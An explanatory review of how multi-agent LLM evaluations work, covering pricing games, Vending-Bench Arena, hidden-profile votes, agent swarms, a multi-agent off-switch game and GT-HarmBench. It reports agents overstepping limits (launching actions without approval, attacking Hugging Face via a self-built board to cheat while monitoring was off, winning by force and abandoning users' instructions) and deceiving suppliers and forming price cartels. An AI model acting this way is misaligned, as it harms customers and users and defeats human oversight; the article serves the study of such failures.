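# Measuring what many LLM agents do together: observed populations and constructed tests

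## Testing an agent alone, in a built group, and in a population that is observed

Multi-agent evaluation is the study of how AI agents behave when several of them share a market, a website or a body of code. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, combined with instructions, memory and tools so that it can take a series of actions instead of only answering a question. Developers have usually tested agents one at a time. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) surveyed the simulated settings available for testing agents and found them poorly suited to groups.

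A group can behave in ways that no test of a single member predicts, so researchers also study agents together. Some construct an interaction, fix its rules and vary one factor at a time. Others record a population whose behaviour nobody scripted. The two kinds of study can produce numbers that look the same but support quite different conclusions.

### What an agent's behaviour depends on

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is ordinary program code around the model. It writes the prompt (the text the model receives), passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser, and records what has happened so far. It repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without human intervention. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory is whatever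 the harness puts back into the prompt.

The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets up the agent and gives it instructions, largely decides which model the agent runs on, what goal and tools it has, and how much of the past it sees. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore act quite differently. A finding about "GPT-4 agents" is always about GPT-4 in a particular harness with particular instructions.

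Li, Jin and colleagues formalize this dependence. An agent has a policy π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability that it takes action aₜ at step t, given the history hₜ of everything it has observed, done and received as reward. The environment then moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which depends on the old state and the agent's action. With N agents in the same environment, the new state depends on all their actions, and the probability becomes P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ¹, …, aₜᴺ). Each agent's action affects what the others observe and, through their histories, what they do next. A set of agents that can affect one another in this way, directly or through a shared environment, is a population. An operator who rewrites one agent's instructions can change how all the others behave without changing theirs.

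### One question, put in four ways

Suppose that several shops sell the same product and each leaves its prices to an agent. Do the agents end up fixing prices?

Economists compare prices with two reference points. In the standard model of price competition, named after Joseph Bertrand, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. A single owner of all the shops would charge the much higher monopoly price. Economists call prices above the competitive level supracompetitive, whether or not the sellers agreed on them. "Price fixing" can mean either a price that stays high or an agreement to keep it high, and studies differ in which they record.

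A single-agent evaluation scores one agent on a task with no other agents present. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran one as a preliminary test: they gave LLMs a monopoly and picked the version of GPT-4 that did best. The researcher sets the demand, the costs and the goal, and records prices and profit. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, used a longer task in which one agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, but performance often deteriorated over time. Tests like these can show whether an agent can run a business. They can't show whether it would fix prices, because it has no competitors to collude with and a monopolist maximizes profit by charging a high price anyway.

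In a constructed test, the researcher puts several agents together and fixes their roles, rules, incentives and the length of the interaction to measure a chosen outcome. Fish and colleagues tested two GPT-4 sellers of closely competing products that could see each other's prices but could not exchange messages. Prices settled above the competitive level. This finding is limited to high prices, for that model under those rules.

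A persistent world is a shared environment that researchers set up and then leave running for weeks or months with few set tasks. Emergence World and the AI Village are examples. To study price fixing in one, a researcher would give the agents money, goods and a way to talk, and then wait. The agents might open shops and make deals with their rivals, or they might never trade, which would leave the question unanswered. The researcher would then have to search a long record of messages and transactions for any price fixing.

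The nearest case with sellers is Vending-Bench Arena, which is more tightly controlled. Typically four agents each run a vending business at the same location for a simulated year, serve the same customers and can email one another. Andon Labs, the company behind it, fixes the agents' role and scores each on its profit, but the instructions contain nothing on how to treat rivals. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 20 runs in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They searched archived copies of the agents' inputs and found no terms related to deception or collusion in the 52 of 58 that were machine-readable. The agents sent 2,583 emails, and an LLM classifier labelled 12.6% of them as misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation, threats and collusion. About a fifth of the misaligned emails, or roughly one in forty of all emails,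 involved collusion.

So agents do propose or hint at collusion when nobody has suggested it to them. The researchers judged each email by its content, whatever the sender did next, so we can infer little from the figure about the prices customers paid. Agents may not do what they propose. In a later contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

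An observational study records a population without assigning the agents' tasks, models or partners. There still seems to be no such study of LLM sellers. The closest work is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which covers older pricing software at German petrol stations. Nobody had a list of which stations used the software or when they started, so the economists inferred adoption from abrupt changes in each station's pricing pattern. Stations also choose whether to adopt, perhaps for reasons that would have changed their margins anyway. To address this, the economists used adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which an individual station does not make, as a stand-in for the station's own choice.

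Margins rose only at stations that had competitors, and in markets with two or three stations, only where every station had adopted the software. In the working-paper version, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted it. This again suggests the answer is yes in the sense of a high price, and this time real customers paid it. The researchers could not rerun the same town without the software.

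| | Who chooses the agents | Who sets the task | Typical size and length | Can researchers repeat the run? | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent evaluation | The researcher | The researcher | One agent; from one short task to a simulated year | Yes, cheaply | What this agent can do when alone |
| Constructed test | The researcher | The researcher, along with rules and incentives | Two agents or more; a fixed number of rounds | Yes, from the same starting state | That a named factor changes the outcome under the stated rules |
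| Persistent world | The researcher | Largely the agents themselves | Often tens of agents or fewer; weeks or months | In principle, at a high cost in time | That a behaviour can arise without a set task, and how it developed |
| Observational study | Many separate operators | Operators and agents | Up to tens of thousands of agents; weeks or longer | No | How common a behaviour was in that population; causes only with further assumptions |

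### A scale of control

The table's rows mark ranges on a scale of how much the researcher decides, and many studies fall between two rows. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, describes how the vending machine test moved along this scale, from one machine to a version that lasts a simulated year and then to an arena of competing agents. Li, Acquisti and colleagues tested twelve models both alone and among rivals. Competition lowered average profit from $3,076 to $1,447, although three of the models earned slightly more with it.

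A researcher can also control some parts of a study and leave others open. In the Arena, Andon Labs chooses the models, the role, the score and the length, as in any constructed test, but does not fix what the agents write to one another, as in a persistent world. What the researcher fixed in a given study is usually more informative than the study's label.

The main advantage of control is that an experimenter can repeat a run, which is one complete history of a population from its starting state. Fish and colleagues point out that when the sellers are software, an experimenter can also go back to any moment in a run, change one thing and let events continue from there. This is impossible with human subjects or a live website. Someone who observes a single platform has only one run, however many agents took part.

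A researcher who tightly controls a test mostly finds what she thought to look for. If two sellers have no message channel, for example, the test cannot reveal whether one would propose a minimum price to the other. Looser control leaves more room for unexpected behavior, but that behavior is harder to count. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of an open-ended world of LLM agents, notes that statistical measures need categories specified beforehand, while open-ended worlds produce structures that nobody anticipated.

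Controlled tests came first. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers use rewards to train several programs in a shared game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gave that field a suite of more than 80 test scenarios, without language, for two to sixteen players. The researchers reasoned that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so changing an agent's companions creates a new test within the same game. They summarised this as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario", where the substrate is the map with its rules and the background population consists of agents they trained in advance. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, which are the majority in some scenarios and in others are a minority that must adopt the habits of the background population.

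Two years later, in *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) put twenty-five LLM agents in a small simulated town. Each agent kept a record of its experiences in plain language, condensed it into more general reflections and used both to plan its day. The study aimed for believable human behaviour and did little to measure risk, but its town already had the memory and open-ended daily life of later persistent worlds. Open platforms such as Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents can post, comment and vote, appeared in early 2026. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) uses a three-week archive of Moltbook with 90,704 active agents. No researcher selected these agents, and the archive does not record their underlying models.

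### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is how well a study shows that the factor it names caused the result. Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of their sellers' instructions that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One version repeated the goal of long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a price below the competitor's typically sells more. They ran each version 21 times with the rest of the design unchanged, and prices were substantially higher with the version that repeated the profit goal. The case that the wording caused the gap is strong, because nothing else differed systematically between the two sets of runs and a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. The petrol-station study could only approach such a claim indirectly, through decisions made at brand headquarters, and its claim still rests on the assumption that those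 decisions affect a station's margins only through the software.

External validity is how well a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents like those in Fish's experiment in a market for identical goods. These agents saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and posted one price per period. Like Fish's agents, they kept prices high. The researchers then tested LLM sellers that received a summary of past results and, at intervals, issued a probability distribution over prices, from which the system drew the prices for the next stretch. When two such agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

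LLM sellers therefore keep prices high in one deployment but not in another, even where an auditor would find nothing unusual in the model or the prompt. The two deployments differ in several ways, so this comparison alone can't show how much each difference contributes. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for test environments that let researchers characterise the deployment conditions under which a simulated result "should and should not be trusted". This is a stricter requirement than realism, and a fairer one, because every simulation is unrealistic in some way.

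Observing a real population does not automatically give a result external validity. The German margins are real, but they come from one country, one product and software older than LLM agents. Citing them as evidence about LLM sellers means extrapolating to a new setting, as does citing results from a laboratory duopoly.

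## What a test of one agent leaves out

A developer usually can't predict how agents will perform together by adding up their individual scores, because the group's result also depends on things that a test of one agent never varies.

Let Y be the expected value of whatever we care about in the group, such as the price customers pay or the share of decisions the group gets right. Then

Y = F(m, G, E, h)

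where m = (m₁, …, m_N) lists the members, G records who can reach whom, E is the environment with its rules and resources, and h is the history so far. A single-agent evaluation measures F at one point only: one member, nobody to reach, the test's own environment and a history that begins when the test does. It tells us about m. Two groups with exactly the same members, and so the same scores, can still differ in G, E and h, and the scores contain nothing about how F responds to these.

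If F is a sum, f(m₁) + … + f(m_N), the developer can test each agent once and add up the scores. F is close to a sum for twenty agents that each translate a separate document, but not for agents that read one another's messages, edit the same files or sell to the same customers.

### Four sound judgements and a wrong decision

Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three facts in favour of A, and each also knows one fact in favour of B that the others don't. All the facts carry equal weight. Each agent sees three facts for A and one for B, so it sensibly prefers A, and an immediate vote would be unanimous for A. But if the agents pooled what they know, they would have three facts for A and four for B, which favours B. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

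No agent has reasoned badly. If we tested any one of them on its own four facts, A would count as the right answer, and if we gave it all seven, it would pick B.

Discussion can correct the error, but only if the agents share enough of their private facts. An agent that hears two of the others' private facts has a tie, with three facts on each side, and it needs all three before B comes out ahead. Suppose each agent mentions its private fact with probability p, independently of the others, and a tied agent stays with A. If one agent keeps quiet, only that agent knows all four facts for B, and A wins by three votes to one. The group therefore chooses B only if all four agents mention their private facts, which has probability p⁴, or about 66% for p = 0.9 and 24% for p = 0.7. Repeating shared facts can make the error harder to correct. If every agent recites everything it knows, the discussion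 contains twelve mentions of facts for A and four for B, and an agent that counts mentions will still vote for A.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents discussed problems of this kind about hiring, investment and property, then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups built on Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups built on the other models, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

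The models look almost equally good on the solo version, so a developer who ran only that version would miss a difference of about fifty percentage points between the Mythos 5 groups and the next best. The published figures don't show whether agents kept their fact to themselves or mentioned it and were ignored, and these two failures would need different fixes.

### Did the swarm search better?

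Groups can also achieve more than their members' scores suggest, though it is easy to overstate by how much. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, the researchers also ran independent agents, each assigned its own section of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). The independent agents found 21 but used only 6.5 million.

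The swarm made nearly thirteen times as many finds as the independent agents, but it also used about four times as many tokens, so its advantage per token was roughly three to one. The swarm could also search anywhere in each project, whereas the researchers had told the independent agents to search the core directories. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside those directories.

If we count only the other half, the swarm found roughly 4.9 flaws per million tokens against 3.2 for the independent agents, even though it spent some of those tokens elsewhere. Anthropic calls the tokens used per find comparable. That seems fair, since "about half" is a loose figure and 21 finds from one run is a small sample.

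The comparison can't show whether coordination helped, because the swarm's agents could both talk to each other and choose where to look, while the independent agents could do neither. Separating the two effects would require giving independent agents the same freedom to choose and the same budget. The methods seem to complement each other. They found only 12 flaws in common, and the independent agents caught nine that the swarm missed, although it ran much longer.

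An agent that misses a flaw also doesn't hinder any other agent's search. Agents writing a computer game together do depend on one another's code. When Anthropic gave swarms this task, the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the common version fell as the swarm grew from ten agents to eighty, even though the model stayed the same. The fall was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

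### Safe members, unsafe group

Safety, like speed and accuracy, can fail to carry over from one agent to a group. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, William Anderson argues that many safety properties do not "compose", meaning that a group may lack a property that all its members have. He cites a theoretical result and an experiment.

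*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a theory of corrigibility, the property that an agent lets people oversee it and switch it off. In the single-agent version, the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It doesn't know the true value u of its action, but believes that u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The person knows u and approves with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent is corrigible if it expects at least as much value from waiting as from either alternative. This holds exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), so the agent defers when it is unsure enough about u, given how error-prone it believes the person is.

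Two agents now each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to bring in 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ = β = 1, the cutoff is 0.5, so each agent is barely corrigible on its own. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the joint payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

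| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait (an expected payoff of 0.49 against 0.48). But if both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better to launch too (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 has no reason to return to waiting. Both launch without approval, and no other pair of choices is stable. Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other's campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

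Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem can't arise if the payoff from actions taken together is the sum of their separate payoffs. In that case, any number of agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together, because the others' contribution is the same whatever one agent does and so cancels out when that agent compares its options. A small departure from the sum is enough to remove this guarantee. Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate payoffs. When the other agent acts, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action values it at 0.55, which is over the cutoff.

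The proof covers idealised agents that move simultaneously, cannot communicate and hold fixed beliefs. The margins in the advertising example are also tiny, although Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other ways of combining payoffs. An earlier version of the paper uses a simpler game between two nations' cyber-defence systems, in which there are two stable outcomes: both systems wait (6 points each) or both act (3 points each). Which outcome occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do. These results don't establish how often real agents would behave this way, but they do show that agents that each pass a shutdown test alone may still fail as a group.

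For evidence from actual LLMs, Anderson cites *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams of agents that had different roles and a common goal. In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy wrote a business proposal for a scenario based on conduct that US federal agencies had alleged to be unlawful. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender, for which false stories drew more views, or a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. Each task had a business score and an ethics score. The ethics score measured how well the proposals followed the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, it counted recommended misinformation or missed sepsis cases.

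With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. Part of the ethics gap came from refusals, because single agents declined more often and refusals were scored as perfectly ethical. Excluding refusals reduced the gap in the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. An LLM graded the responses, but crowdworkers (not ethicists) who rated 74 of the proposals blind also rated the single agents much higher on ethics, at 0.72 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

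The transcripts suggest how it happened. A manager agent split the work, and agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, seldom considered ethics. Some agents with a broader view did object, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. This resembles a hidden profile, except that the group neglects an objection instead of a fact that only some members know. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

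Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the newer Opus 4.5. Ethics is scored from 0 to 1, and a negative gap in the table means that organisations scored lower than single agents.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 | Change in the single agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 |

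In the consultancy tasks, the organisations improved by about half the scale, while the single agent's score hardly moved. Someone who tested only single agents would have concluded that little had changed. On the news task, they would have seen a clear improvement, but not that the organisations were still as far behind the single agent as before.

Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap for Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini had trouble even sending emails in the right format. So the study shows that, for some models and tasks, the members' individual conduct can fail to carry over to the group.

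Anderson sees the same pattern in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already doing it. He admits that the agents probably found their improvised message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring and reduced the models' tendency to refuse. I think this case is weak evidence that a group corrupts sound members, because these agents may not have been sound to begin with.

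### What developers publish

Developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anderson claimed in August 2026 that the only multi-agent evaluations in these cards were Vending-Bench Arena, the contest between vending businesses, and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic has published several cards since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published later in September, summarises tests of the model as a coding agent and as a computer user, its ability to run a simulated influence campaign, and its resistance to planted instructions. These tests score the conduct of one agent. Anthropic's *Claude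 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest models in November. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, their card includes a section on the propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. These examples fit Anderson's claim but don't establish that it still holds for every card, so it is safest read as a description of August 2026.

Even one test with several agents, such as the Arena, can reveal behaviour that a test of one agent leaves out. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* described how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there and raised the price of bottled water to $3. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced such behaviour to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

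A later comparison is more favorable to solo testing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs of each model and four Arena games in which the three competed. Alone, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Opus 5.5 with $9,235. In the Arena, they averaged $10,530, $7,930 and $8,094, respectively. The solo runs correctly identified the winner, but they didn't show that competition would reduce Opus 5.5's balance by about 12% and the other two balances by at least twice that share. Four games are a small sample, however. Andon Labs found no collusion this time, but all three models deceived their suppliers, which solo runs can also detect because they include suppliers.

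### How far single-agent tests can go

Single-agent tests are cheap, and a researcher can repeat them hundreds of times. If something goes wrong, the researcher has only one agent to examine, whereas tracing a bad decision by 45 agents may take days. The consultancy and sepsis results for Opus 4.5 also suggest that better training of individual models helps groups.

A stronger argument for single-agent tests is that an agent acts on its history, so it makes no difference whether real peers or a researcher wrote the messages in it. In principle, a tester can reproduce any situation the agent would meet in a group and observe what it does. Anderson concedes that single-agent tests might in theory elicit the same worrying behaviour.

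Anthropic ran a test much like this. One agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could work out which scout to distrust. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Gullibility is a fault in an individual agent, so a tester can find it with no other model present. The same is true of lying to suppliers, obeying a planted instruction or joining a cartel when a scripted rival proposes one.

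But a script contains only what its writer thought to include. Before July, a tester could have shown an agent a message in which a peer recommended cheating, but she would first have had to imagine that agents in supposedly separate runs would build themselves a message board. Scripted peers also don't react to the agent being tested. The scouts keep reporting as before whatever the listener does, whereas in the advertising game the trouble comes entirely from each agent's response to the other. As Anderson says, we can't learn from tests of single agents how a swarm would develop or what it could do.

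Scripts are least useful where no member of the group does anything that looks seriously wrong. In the hidden profile, every agent judges its own evidence correctly. One agent that checks a shared job queue thirty times a second is a nuisance, but a system can cope with it. When Anthropic had agents manage such queues without any other way to coordinate, they all ended up doing this. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

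## How constructed multi-agent tests work and what they have found

A constructed test usually starts with a situation that economists or psychologists already understand, so the researcher knows in advance what each result would mean. Price competition is a convenient example because a few numbers describe it completely.

### A market with three sellers

Suppose three agents sell the same product, and each unit costs them 10. Each of 100 buyers wants one unit, will pay up to 20, and buys from the cheapest seller. Sellers who tie for the lowest price share the buyers equally.

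| Prices | Profit in that round |
|---|---|
| All three charge 20 | 333 each |
| One charges 19, the others 20 | 900 for the seller at 19, nothing for the others |
| All three charge 11 | 33 each |
| All three charge 10 | 0 |

In a single round, each seller gains by undercutting the others, so competition drives profit towards zero. When the game is repeated, undercutting can earn less than colluding. If rivals respond to a cut to 19 by charging 10 for good, the seller who made the cut earns 900 once and nothing afterwards, whereas sellers who all stay at 20 have each earned 1,000 after three rounds. With eight sellers, each earns only 125 a round at the shared price, so staying at 20 takes eight rounds to earn more than undercutting. The number of sellers and the length of the game therefore determine how attractive collusion is before any LLM takes part.

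### Turning the game into a test

Choosing this interaction gives the researcher two reference points, a total profit of 0 under full competition and 1,000 under a perfect cartel. It also limits what the agents can do. A seller can set a price, but it can't improve the product, leave the market or buy out a rival, even if a real seller might prefer to.

Next the experimenter sets the payoffs and decides what each agent knows. The payoffs let her adjust the temptation to undercut as finely as she likes. What the agents know determines the ways they can collude. Sellers that see one another's past prices can punish an undercut, and sellers with a private channel can also make an agreement. Whether they know which round is the last matters too, because nobody can punish an undercut made in that round.

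The researcher then assigns models and roles. Unlike someone studying an open platform, she knows the model, instructions and memory behind every agent. Most researchers use the same model for every agent, which makes models easy to compare but also makes the group unusually uniform. In an early version of Anthropic's game-writing experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or defect, the agents all adopted the same strategy, defected at the same moment and lost much of their reward. A group of different models might have avoided both outcomes.

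The researcher keeps everything else fixed and varies one factor, for example by giving the sellers a private channel in half of the runs. If prices are higher in those runs, the channel is the likely cause, at least for three sellers with a cost of 10. The channel might matter more with eight sellers. Testing every group size from three to eight, with and without the channel, would take 240 runs, at 20 for each of the twelve settings.

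An experimenter needs to repeat each run because LLMs respond partly at random and a small early difference can grow. Rounds within a run don't count as repeats, since the price in round 51 of a pricing game depends on what happened in round 50. Twenty-one runs of 300 rounds contain 6,300 rounds but only 21 independent observations. The experimenter also can't speed up a run by playing its rounds in parallel, so long games tend to have few repeats.

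Finally, she scores the outcome. A natural score is total profit divided by 1,000, so that a common price of 15 gives 0.5. This puts every run on the same scale but records only total profit. Three sellers who all charge 20 score 1 whether they negotiated that price or reached it without communicating.

### What the sellers did

Anthropic ran a pricing game of this kind with three to eight agents, who paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximize their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

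Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the first is better evidence of it. Competition also produces identical prices, as when all three sellers in the table charge 10. Matching prices point to collusion only if they stay well above cost, and Anthropic reports the matching without the price level. Even an explicit floor doesn't guarantee high prices, because agents can break their agreements, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending contest.

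A numerical score avoids this ambiguity. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, March 2025), a set of economic tests, had two copies of a model compete on price for 300 periods and repeated this 21 times per model. The score measures how far prices exceed the competitive level, which counts as 0. GPT-4o scored 0.71, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.42. These models are now several generations old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

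The economists call this a litmus test, in contrast to a benchmark, where a higher score means a better model. A higher score here means more profit for the sellers but higher prices for the buyers, so the two groups would prefer different scores. In another of their litmus tests, an agent assigns workers to tasks and has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay. On a scale from 0 (all equality) to 1 (all revenue), GPT-4o scored 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.16.

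Even a model that assigned workers at random would get a score, so the economists also asked each model to pursue only one of the two goals. GPT-4o and Claude did this well, which suggests that their balance between the goals reflects a tendency rather than incompetence. Gemini did it less reliably, so its score of 0.33 is harder to interpret.

A third test asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later. The more patient a model was, the more it colluded, as we would expect from the three-seller game, where a shared price is profitable only after several rounds. But this result comes from only three models, and two random rankings of three items agree one time in six.

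### Known answers and incompatible goals

For questions of fact, a researcher can build the right answer into the test. In the earlier experiment with four scripted scouts, one of them unreliable, Anthropic wrote the world the scouts report on, so it knows which route is fastest, which reports are false and when the listener has seen enough to notice the unreliable scout. Anthropic never tells the listener that a source might lie.

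Anthropic compared each model with two simple policies. One trusts every scout and averages the reports, and the other drops the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. If the model's accuracy is a, the trusting policy's is a₀ and the careful policy's is a₁, then (a − a₀)/(a₁ − a₀) is the fraction of the gap between the policies that the model closes. For example, if the trusting policy scored 60% and the careful one 90%, a model at 75% would close half the gap. Newer models closed more of the gap than older ones.

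The comparison with the policies matters because raw accuracy depends on how often the scout lies and how much its lies affect the decision. Still, a high score doesn't necessarily show good judgement in general. An agent that dismissed every lone dissenter would do well against one liar but badly in a hidden profile, where the lone dissenter may hold the decisive fact. Anthropic likewise notes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other.

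Another of Anthropic's designs has no single right answer. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It based the setup on a situation it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and conflict followed. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or remained unsettled.

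A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the categories describe only how each episode ended. Some Mythos 5 episodes count as truces even though one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so the 98% doesn't mean that the agents were peaceful throughout. In several episodes, they agreed to hold a contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether we would rather the agents had stopped and asked. Some did ask for a human to intervene.

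### Safety dilemmas written as games

Experiments like these take effort to build, and each covers one situation. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) aimed for breadth instead with *GT-HarmBench*. They had GPT-5.1 search a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks kept at MIT for those that involve several parties with a strategic choice to make, and it found 604. GPT-5.1 then matched each risk to standard games with two players and two options, wrote a scenario for each match and graded the results. The benchmark now contains 1,535 scenarios.

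Cobben and colleagues put each scenario to 15 models and counted how often a model, playing against itself, reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff. In one scenario, two rival states choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Each state does best by accelerating while the other holds back, but both are worse off if both accelerate than if both hold back, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

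| Game | The difficulty | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% | 2% and 98% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to yield, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 36% and 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 23% and 68% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation is best but risky if the other doesn't join | 57% | 20% and 85% |
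| Coordination | Both only need to pick the same option | 80% | 50% and 92% |
| No Conflict | None; included as a check | 100% | 96% and 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. EuroSafe AI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety* summarises an earlier version with 2,009 scenarios, which gave almost the same results, 62% overall and 44% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Individual models differed widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus almost always cooperated and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did.

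We also can't read the remaining 39% as a failure rate for military crises or elections. GPT-5.1 matched the average risk to three different games, so the same danger may appear as a Prisoner's Dilemma in one scenario and a Stag Hunt in another. Nearly a third of all scenarios are Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the same models would have had a different overall score with a different mix of games.

Cobben and colleagues also found that a model's score depends partly on how the scenario is written. When they added the numerical payoffs to the story, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the Coordination game, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 points, because some models had coordinated by picking whichever option came first.

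Each player chooses once, without seeing what the other does, so the researchers can ask a model for its two choices separately and combine them afterwards. This makes a large benchmark affordable and lets them pair different models at no extra cost (mixed pairs did 6 points worse). But it's close to a single-agent evaluation, and it leaves out the retaliation and agreements that collusion in the pricing game depends on. *GovSim*, an earlier project that EuroSafe AI lists, includes both. Its agents share a limited resource, discuss its use each month and face the consequences. Most models failed to sustain the resource, with survival rates below 54%.

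In GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues tested five remedies, such as contracts and a trusted mediator, on six models. They added each remedy as text in the scenario, so the players exchanged no messages. The mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. It recommends an action to each player, so part of this gain may reflect the models' willingness to follow advice.

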